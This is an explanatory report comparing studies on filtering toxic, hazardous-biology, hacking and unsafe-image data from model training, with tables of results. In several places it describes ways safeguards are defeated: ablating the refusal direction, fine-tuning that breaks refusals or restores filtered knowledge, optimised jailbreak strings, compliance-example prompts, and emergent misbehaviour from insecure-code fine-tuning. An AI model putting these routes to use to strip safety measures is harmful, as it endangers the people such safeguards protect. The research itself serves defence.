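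Access to the weights also allows more thorough attacks. When Minder and colleagues removed the activation pattern that produces refusals, every model became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained with comments lost the most resistance. Fine-tuning on harmless chemistry lessons raised the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in one safety example for every 20 chemistry examples brought it back to about 2%, but an attacker has no reason to do that. Filtering doesn't protect refusals from such attacks either, but it can leave the model with less to reveal once the refusals are gone.

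Personal information is closer to weapons than to insults, because a single leaked address can endanger someone. In the 2023 attacks, the most effective prompt against the conditional model was a list of email addresses, which drew one detected item for every 17 characters. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew one for every 28. A model that continues a list of addresses is following the context despite its good tag. The detector also counts invented addresses, so this result doesn't show that real ones leaked. On average across all attack prompts, the conditional model did much better than the ordinary one.

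For this kind of harm, developers can delete the item and keep the rest of the sentence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes removing duplicate documents, since a model is more likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in its training data.

Fraud and other common crimes are harder to judge. Much of the advice is easy to find online, so the model's knowledge adds little for a patient criminal, but a model that can write thousands of convincing messages a day adds a lot. For these crimes, the objection is stronger the more the model adds to what a person could do without it.

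This problem may apply to bad habits as well as dangerous facts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations. When the models were then trained on ordinary helpful answers, the misbehaviour faded in standard tests, but it persisted when the prompt set up a coding task, even after the largest amount of this training. These models were not trained with tags, so the evidence is indirect. But conditional training deliberately teaches a model to write unacceptable text in one context, and a prompt that resembles that context may lead the model to write such text again.

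## Filtering toxic text: what strict and lenient cutoffs did

Several teams have tested how strictly to filter toxic text out of training data. They trained a new model for each cutoff or share of toxic text they tried. "Toxic" here means insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups. Because this label is about how people express themselves, the results may not hold for filtering dangerous knowledge.

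A developer usually wants a model that rarely produces toxic text but can still recognise it. Stricter filters have tended to weaken both abilities.

### Three cutoffs in 2021

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective at cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. To measure toxic output, they had each model continue the opening of a text 25 times and checked whether Perspective scored any continuation above 0.5. They also measured each model's loss on C4 documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 ("harmless" in the table) and on those it scored 0.5 or higher ("toxic").

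| Cutoff | Documents kept | Toxic output after harmless openings | Toxic output after toxic openings | Loss on harmless text | Loss on toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

More than half of the reduction in toxic output came from the first cut, which removed 15% of the documents. Lowering the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the share removed to 43% but reduced toxic output by only 7 or 8 percentage points. All three cutoffs were very strict. C4's keyword filter had already removed the crudest pages, and only 0.6% of the remaining documents scored 0.5 or higher, so nearly everything these filters removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless.

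The higher loss on toxic text is partly what a developer wants, since a model that predicts abuse badly also writes less of it. On harmless text, the loss hardly changed until the strictest cutoff. The model trained with that cutoff predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, was 34.9%, against 50.1% without filtering. Losses were larger on text by and about minority groups than the averages show. The model was also slightly worse at recognizing toxicity; a classifier that used its internal activations had an F1 of 0.73, down from 0.78.

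Checking the output worked better than any of the training filters. The unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. This cut toxic output to 5% after harmless openings and 31% after toxic ones, with no retraining. Combining this check with the strictest training filter cut it further, to 1% and 8%.

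A lenient filter can also remove mostly harmless text. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) placed a hateful sentence after the opening of each document and scored the document by the probability a language model assigned to that sentence. Human raters checked a sample from the highest-scoring tenth of documents. They called 9.4% harmful and 83% harmless, and another 5.9% discussed or opposed hateful views. The final cutoff removed 3.7% of the data. The resulting model's worst outputs were less toxic, but the model did slightly worse on LAMBADA and another word-prediction test.

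Filtering with the word list made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, not just offensive text. The tests contain some offensive text, which a filtered model should predict badly. In the second test, 2.3% of the examples contained a word from the researchers' list of obscenities. But the gap in scores remained when the researchers removed such examples. On the cleaned LAMBADA, a small model trained on unfiltered text scored 48.9%, and one trained on text filtered with the word list scored 46.2%, almost exactly as before.

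### Five cutoffs and a reversed filter

Perspective's documentation recommends cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. Longpre and colleagues covered that range with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They tested question answering on some 30 datasets. For recognition, they fine-tuned each model on collections of hateful and offensive text and tested it on new examples. They also trained a model with an inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents, those that scored below 0.06. The results on C4, as percentage changes from the model trained on everything, were:

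| Cutoff | Data kept | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Inverse filter | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |

The most lenient cutoff did almost nothing, and its gain of 0.2 could easily be chance because there was only one model per setting. At a cutoff of 0.7, toxic output fell by about a quarter, while question answering and recognition each fell by less than 2%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the model's purpose, but it is better than that of the original C4 word list, which reduced toxic output by about the same amount (25.6%) but removed 21% of the data instead of 14%.

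Recognition dropped sharply when the cutoff went from 0.5 to 0.3. Most of that drop came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hateful messages. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the Pile, a mixture of books, papers, code and web pages, the same step lowered recognition by only 1.1 points, so the sharp drop may be specific to C4 or to one training run. Recognition moved in the same general direction on both datasets. The inverse filter gave the best recognition on every test but also led to more toxic output.

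Longpre and colleagues' cutoff of 0.3 removed 39% of their data, while Welbl and colleagues' stricter cutoff of 0.2 removed only 15% in 2021. This is probably because Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that still included the pages with listed obscenities. The same cutoff can therefore give very different acceptance rates in different experiments, even with the same classifier and nominally the same dataset.

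### Less toxicity or less text

A stricter filter also leaves less text to train on, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the fall in question-answering performance. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models given strictly filtered text were trained on fewer distinct documents.

Other results from the same study suggest that a filter's effect depends on which documents it removes as well as how much text it removes. The inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 cutoff, but it improved question answering while the 0.9 cutoff made it worse. A quality filter removed over half of C4, and both question answering and recognition still improved slightly. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were on average two and a half times as long as the rest and scored higher for quality, so a toxicity filter also removes a lot of good prose.

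The trade-off between recognising and producing toxicity appears even when text is removed without a toxicity classifier. Books, which make up about 7% of the text in the Pile, tend to be well written but also contain swearing and sex. Leaving them out reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition of toxicity by 1.3%.

A better-controlled experiment would keep the amount of text fixed. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a filter that does this by replacing every example that scores above 0.25 with clean text. Another option is to keep all the clean text and vary only how much toxic text is added to it.

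### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each model twice to reduce the influence of chance.

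Longpre and colleagues had suggested that developers should protect a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards. Li and colleagues tested this approach by prompting each model to be respectful or by steering it. To steer a model, researchers find the direction in its internal activations that best separates toxic text from other text, then push the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes. A strong push can damage the text in other ways, which shows up as a higher loss.

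The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 10%. Each pair of toxicity scores (0 to 100) covers two prompt sets, ToxiGen (statements about minority groups) and RealToxicityPrompts (openings of web texts).

| Treatment | 0% 4chan: toxicity | Loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 and 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 and 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 and 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 and 24.8 | 2.62 |
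| Weak steering | 36.3 and 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 and 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 and 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 and 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 and 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 and 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, as expected if models imitate their training data. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model. On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data. At higher shares, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

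Comparing the models at the same steering strength somewhat overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering raised its loss more. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. The 4chan model with weak steering (loss 2.65) was much less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model with medium steering (2.72), and about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. With medium steering, the 4chan model (2.85) was again much less toxic on ToxiGen than the strongly steered clean model (2.88), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Strong steering added 0.61 to the 4chan model's loss. As a rough comparison, the losses of Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered models with 1.4 billion and 417 million parameters differed by 0.25.

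Few developers steer their models this way, so the results for ordinary post-training may matter more. Li and colleagues tried both fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: toxicity | Loss | DPO: toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
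| 0% | 39.3 and 28.0 | 2.68 | 38.9 and 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.4 and 26.2 | 2.69 | 33.9 and 19.9 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.6 and 25.8 | 2.71 | 27.5 and 13.0 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.5 and 25.8 | 2.73 | 26.9 and 13.2 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.2 and 26.4 | 2.75 | 29.3 and 16.0 | 2.75 |

The 4chan text made DPO much more effective, with almost no increase in loss, but barely helped fine-tuning. With 10% 4chan text, DPO left less than half as much toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts as it did with none, which is the study's best evidence for keeping toxic text. Fine-tuning may have benefited less because it only gives the model good answers to imitate, while DPO also gives it worse ones to move away from.

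The added text did little harm to general ability. The average score on eight standard tests was 0.52 without 4chan text and 0.51 with the most. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 32.8% at a 20% share of 4chan text, then fell back at higher shares. Guessing gives about 25%, so the test is not very informative for models this weak.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on about 80% of requests for both models. With strong steering, it worked on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That is a difference of 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance.

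### A cleaner direction for toxicity

Why would a model be easier to detoxify after training on more abuse? Li and colleagues start from the idea that a network has to represent more features of text than its activations have dimensions. Some features must therefore share directions. They measure how much feature *i* overlaps with the others by its entanglement:

E(*i*) = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

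Each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, so entanglement runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same or the exactly opposite direction). If toxicity and a harmless feature have an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the harmless feature, which is how steering spoils other aspects of a text.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a tiny network with four dimensions on sequences containing 12 features, some of which they made rarer than the rest. The rare features were more entangled, but as the researchers added data containing them, their entanglement fell towards the average of the others, about 0.8. Toxicity may be a similarly rare feature in a corpus like C4.

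Researchers trained a simple classifier on each of 384 internal components of the full-sized models to separate toxic from harmless sentences. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, a small but statistically clear difference. The 4chan model also had more components with high accuracy, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 most accurate.

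This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't fully explain the results. More toxic text should keep making the direction cleaner, yet steering worked less well when the share of toxic text rose above 10%. Perhaps the model's tendency to write abuse eventually grows faster than the ability to suppress it. Li and colleagues don't answer this question and say developers should find the right share by experiment. Their 10% figure comes from small models and one unusually abusive forum, and it is far higher than the share of toxic text in most web collections.

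Perspective scored all the outputs, and Welbl and colleagues had found that it produces many false positives on text from heavily detoxified models. False positives would make the steered models look more toxic than they are, so they can't explain the very low scores. Incoherence might explain them, since a model whose loss has risen to 3.23 may write too poorly to produce a recognizable insult.

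### Toxic text compared with toxicity tags

Li and colleagues compared their approach with MEDA and INST, two kinds of conditional training from Prabhumoye and colleagues' *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). MEDA puts a toxicity score in front of each training text, such as "toxicity: 0.1", while INST puts a sentence there, such as "This is a non-toxic post." To get harmless text, the developer starts the prompt in the same way. In the original experiments, MEDA cut the probability of toxic output by 54% and INST by 61%, with no loss of accuracy on five standard tests. INST also made the models slightly better at detecting bias, so tagging may avoid the trade-off between recognizing toxic text and not producing it.

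In Li and colleagues' comparison, the tags substantially reduced toxicity only on ToxiGen, where MEDA scored 22.0 and INST 19.0, about half the clean model's 41.4. On RealToxicityPrompts they scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly below the clean model's 31.2. Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts and had a lower loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the artificial phrases distort the language the model learns.

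The comparison may be unfair to the tags, however. It lists MEDA and INST alongside the models without 4chan text. If those two trained on C4 alone, nearly every document would have had a low score, and a model can learn very little from a tag that hardly varies. Tagging the 4chan posts would have been a stronger test, since a developer could both add toxic text and tag it.

### Images and the unsafe output that filtering leaves

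The May 2026 study *No Safe Dose* supports strict filtering, at least for image generators. Its researchers trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about eight million images each, of which a classifier had labeled 0%, 1.2%, 5% or 9.6% unsafe. The unsafe images showed nudity, violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. Each version then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit something unsafe.

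| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe training images made no difference when requests were harmless, but for adversarial prompts, the first few mattered most. Cutting the share of unsafe images from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one point, while removing the last 1.2% lowered it by four. So a lenient cutoff that catches only half of the unsafe images in a badly contaminated collection may achieve very little, because most of the benefit comes from catching nearly all of them.

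The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when spread among eight million images and 26.2% when spread among one million. For a developer, the acceptance rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the result, which depends on how much unsafe material remains among the accepted images.

Even with no training images labeled unsafe, about one in six generated images was unsafe. To check whether the filter had missed some unsafe images, the researchers kept only training images that four classifiers all labeled safe. This stricter definition removed another 14.7% of the images but lowered unsafe output only to 13.6%. With two smaller training pools of equal size, unsafe output was 13.8% under the strict definition and 15.3% under the usual one. Because most of the earlier training images were computer-generated, the researchers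 also tried real photographs with the usual filter, and unsafe output rose to 23.1%.

The researchers conclude that the model can assemble unsafe pictures from safe parts. A model that has learned to draw knives, people and red liquid separately can produce a picture of a stabbing without having seen one. The model's output of nudity and sexual content depended strongly on the training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship, perhaps because they depend more on context than on any particular object. A single cutoff for all categories will therefore be stricter than necessary for some of them.

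Filtering had no measurable effect on picture quality. On FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), the filtered model scored 28.1 and the model with 1.2% unsafe images scored 27.9. The filter removed only about one image in 80, which may explain why this result looks better than those for text. Question answering didn't suffer either when Longpre and colleagues used their most lenient cutoff, which removed 2% of the text.

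Later training weakened the benefit of cleaner data. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive, safe pictures, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the cleanest model and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the most contaminated one. The gap between them narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. This need not happen with language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code barely changed models' rates of misaligned behaviour, whatever the pretraining mix.

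### Whether the results conflict

In all the studies, untreated models produced more toxic or unsafe output when their training data contained more toxic or unsafe material, for both text and images. Li and colleagues' surprising result came after a treatment that uses what the model has learned about toxicity. *No Safe Dose* did not test such a treatment, because it fine-tuned models on beautiful pictures, which does not train them to avoid ugly ones.

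The image study tried a safer text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. With it, 13.0% of output was unsafe when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and 9.6% when none were, so clean data still helped. Clean data also still helped when Welbl and colleagues added a check on finished text. Both safeguards work outside the model trained on the data, so that model's ability to recognise harm doesn't improve them.

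One of the 2021 results is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues'. Welbl and colleagues also tried steering their models by adjusting the models' activations, using a method called PPLM. On toxic prompts, steering reduced toxic output from 87% to 76% in the unfiltered model and from 41% to 37% in the most strictly filtered one. The filtered model stayed far less toxic, although its activations separated toxic text slightly less well. Perhaps PPLM was too weak to exploit the difference. Unfiltered C4 also had very little toxic text, much less than the 5% in Li and colleagues' smallest addition. A small amount may be enough to teach a model to write abuse but too little to give it a distinct concept of abuse.

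The need to recognize toxic text explains much of the apparent disagreement about filtering. Rathi and Radford point out that to refuse toxic requests, a model must tell toxic text from other text that uses the same words, which is hard to learn without examples. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that keeping bad data helps only with tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require precise knowledge.

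These results favour a lenient toxicity cutoff for a company that trains a chat model with DPO and keeps the weights private. A developer who publishes a base model without further safety training has more reason to be strict, because users get the untreated model, and Li and colleagues' base model was more toxic when its training data included 4chan text. Steering doesn't change this, since anyone who runs the model can switch it off. DPO does alter the weights, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO only bypassed the mechanism that produces toxic text, and a fairly simple change to the model brought the toxicity back.

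## Filtering dangerous knowledge: how much harmless science is lost

A developer who filters abuse out of training data may still want the model to recognise an insult. Developers filter out methods for making biological weapons so that the model never learns them and even a jailbreak can't extract them. This filtering also removes useful material on related subjects. For example, a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals could help a vaccine developer as well as someone planning an attack. Two experiments published in August 2025 measured both the dangerous knowledge that filtering removed and some of the harmless knowledge lost with it.

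### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of classifier for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that used the least compute counted names from a list of dangerous substances and organisms. The second weighed pairs of neighbouring words. The third was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the fourth was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules in its prompt. The fifth used two language models, one ordinary and one specialised in weapons text. If the specialised model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one, the document probably covered similar topics.

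The researchers had no labelled web pages for testing these classifiers, so they had Sonnet write test documents. They treated its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as harmless. For the harmful documents, they had a version of Sonnet without safety training answer questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need.

Prompted Sonnet did best on these documents but, as the first section described, made the filter worse when used as a second check. Models trained on the doubly checked data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although that may be noise. A second check that reviews only flagged documents can only put documents back, including dangerous ones it wrongly clears. One possible reason for the worse result is the gap between synthetic and real documents. The researchers also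 suspect that this kind of harm is too subtle to describe in a prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from labelled examples.

They chose the small fine-tuned classifier and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The filtered set came from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. This avoids the problem in the toxicity study by Longpre and colleagues, where stricter filters also left less text to train on.

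At a cutoff of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and only the part above 25% counts as knowledge:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a result that Chen and colleagues call a 33% reduction. If each model guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%. Both accuracies have a margin of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could be between about 22% and 44%.

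At this cutoff, the filtered model did not do significantly worse on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or chemistry and biology. When the researchers filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. But a model that scores 33.7% on WMDP has very little knowledge of weapons to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a much more capable model would lose.

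### Strict and lenient filters for biology

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out only hazardous biology. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is fairly large for a public experiment. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and exam-style questions.

Both of the researchers' main filters used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on risky biology, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The "strong" filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the late-stage ones. The "weak" filter treated web documents the same way, but in the late stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and discarded only those scoring above 0.0105, which were 4.96% of all late-stage documents. The researchers filled the gaps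 with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still see a similar amount of science.

They also trained two models with the classifier reviewing flagged documents in both stages, one with the same cutoff of 0.0105 and one with a cutoff of 0.5. The scores come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page published by the non-profit laboratory that trained the models:

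| Filter | Late-stage documents removed | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Classifier throughout, cutoff 0.5 | 2.0% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier throughout, cutoff 0.0105 | 5.0% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| "Weak" | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
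| "Strong" | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The hazardous questions are the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on them, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the second version of the test, the model evaluates each option separately, and the option it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing scores 25% in both versions.

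By Anthropic's measure, the weak filter removed 50% of the above-chance knowledge when the model could see the options and 84% when it couldn't. A headline figure such as "33%" therefore depends heavily on how the question is put. (If Anthropic's test contained the same giveaways, some of its models' lead over guessing was test-taking skill.)

### What the filters removed by mistake

In a test set where 36% of the documents were hazardous, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the web. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier marked 0.94% of web documents as hazardous, about a ninth of those the keyword list flagged. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight of every nine web documents the strict filter discarded were harmless.

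Some of this is due to the list of terms. A term could stay on the list if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on risky biology, so up to 60% could come from ordinary biology. The list included "bioinformatics" and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories commonly use to copy DNA.

The classifier spared many harmless documents but not all of them. O'Brien and colleagues printed a random handful of the late-stage documents that the weak filter removed. Among them were:

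- a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19
- an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer
- a translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring
- papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, and an article about rejection of lung transplants

A cutoff of 0.0105 is extremely strict. If the scores were calibrated, it would imply that missing a hazardous document is 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one. The training labels also favored rejection. For some of them, the researchers had a language model judge web pages and told it to reject borderline cases and lean towards rejecting technical text about COVID. They also trained the classifier only on English, which may be why it made mistakes on translation exercises.

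Removing the basketball article does a model almost no harm. Medical papers matter more, and the largest group of removed documents came from a collection of scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their false positive rate was probably high, and they didn't measure it on the actual training data.

### What the comparison says about strictness

Comparing the strong and weak filters is a poor test of how strict a filter should be. The two models trained on the same filtered web text, which made up 91% of their training. In the late stage, the weak filter removed less and its model also got replacement documents about biology, so either change could explain a difference in results. There was also only one model for each filter.

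The stricter filter also did not clearly remove more hazardous knowledge, as the differences between the two models were small enough that they could easily be chance. With the answer options shown, the strong-filter model scored 1.4 points higher than the weak-filter model, a gap of about 12 questions out of 868. With the options hidden, it scored 2.3 points lower. On the full test, which includes the questions that are easy to game, it scored 39.9% against the weak-filter model's 41.2%.

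The strong-filter model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, and the weak-filter model lost 0.1. The weak-filter model's better average on the general tests comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, where it scored 54.1% against the unfiltered model's 47.1%. This doesn't show that filtering improved the model's reading, because LAMBADA scores are unstable. Late-stage training alone cut the unfiltered model's score from 63.0% to 47.1%, and the paper elsewhere reports 51.9% for the same model.

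The two models whose training data was filtered with the classifier throughout make a better comparison, because they differ mainly in the cutoff. The lenient cutoff of 0.5 removed 28% of the above-chance hazardous knowledge with the answer options shown and 61% with them hidden. The strict cutoff of 0.0105 removed 43% and 93%. MMLU scores were almost the same, at 44.1% and 43.9%. The strict cutoff therefore removed considerably more hazardous knowledge with little measured loss on MMLU, but the lenient one achieved more than half of that reduction by removing about 1% of web documents and 2% of late-stage ones. Each cutoff had one training run, so even this comparison is only suggestive.

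In a separate article, O'Brien and colleagues write that their results led them to think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That seems right for general ability, which hardly changed in models that lost nearly a tenth of their training documents.

The evidence is much thinner for science close to the hazard. The researchers tested the models separately on high-school and college biology, and they describe filtering's effect on their general tests, including this one, as minor. They claim no apparent degradation only for abilities outside biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because these subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. That was sensible for their purpose, but the test therefore can't measure losses in harmless virology, where they are most likely.

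An overall MMLU score could easily hide such a loss, because virology, medical genetics and the two biology subjects are only 4 of its 57 subjects. If every subject had the same number of questions, the strong model's 1.7-point drop could come from a 24-point drop in those four and no drop in the others. Nothing suggests that the loss was that large, but the average alone can't rule it out. A multiple-choice exam is also weak evidence of whether a model could still help a virologist plan an experiment.

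### Putting the knowledge back

A filtered model can still use information that a user supplies. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. A chatbot that can search the web may find such a passage by itself. The researchers argue that a person with the same search tool could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for an AI agent that can search, read and combine hundreds of papers without help.

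Once a model's weights are public, anyone can also restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers. The models regained some of the knowledge but stayed below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own activations when a dangerous subject comes up, was far more fragile, and fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid it. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts in their prompts, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. None of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together.

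O'Brien and colleagues admit that 305 million tokens is not very much. They expect good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In the later conference version, they also fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents that the classifier had scored as most hazardous. This restored less knowledge than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers.

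Filtering was much easier to undo in a study of protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. This effect was stronger in larger models, and strict filtering was also more effective in them. But fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest models.

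The British government's AI Security Institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), its summary of a study it published. Scale, an AI company, and its research partners report a similar weakness in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA whose developers had left out dangerous pathogens. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

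The protein study is the best evidence so far that a strict filter can become more selective as models grow, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true of language models. Unlike a protein model, which has no textbooks to draw on, a capable language model might reconstruct a removed method from ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering would then be less effective in larger models.

### Why facts may be easier to filter than manners

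The toxicity studies suggested that a model sometimes needs bad examples to behave well. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests, and Li and colleagues made models easier to detoxify by adding abusive text to their training data. The biology results seem to contradict this.

O'Brien and colleagues think the answer lies in the difference between knowledge and propensities. A propensity is a tendency, such as being rude or trying to comply with any request. It doesn't depend on precise information, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. Someone who has never read an abusive forum can still make an insult from ordinary words. A scientific fact, by contrast, is precise and appears in only a small share of documents. If a filter removes nearly all of those documents, the model can't easily guess which mutation changed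 the behaviour of a particular virus.

To test the idea, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, but much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The grades depended on whether an answer was correct and specific as well as whether the model tried to help, so the result isn't just due to counting useless answers as harmful.

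The explanation is plausible, and it fits what *No Safe Dose* found about images, where a model could assemble violent pictures from harmless parts. But O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation, and the models being compared differ in several ways. The biology models were four times as large, had no chatbot training and were tested on exam questions, while the smaller models were tested on many kinds of harmful requests. A cleaner experiment would filter a propensity out of one set of models' training data and a body of facts out of another's, with everything else the same.

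The line between the two isn't always sharp either. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes a willingness to deceive and some knowledge of how banks write to customers, but that knowledge is widespread. Filtering should therefore work best for facts that are rare, precise and hard to derive from anything else. Hacking is a difficult case, because finding a flaw in a program to attack it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it.

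### A filter in a released model

Most developers have published little about their filters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that some developers reported filtering data for safety, but none described their method, how much data they removed or how this affected the model.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, gave at least one of these figures in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its new model in the three-trillion-parameter class. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while aiming to preserve general programming skill. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws,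 the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

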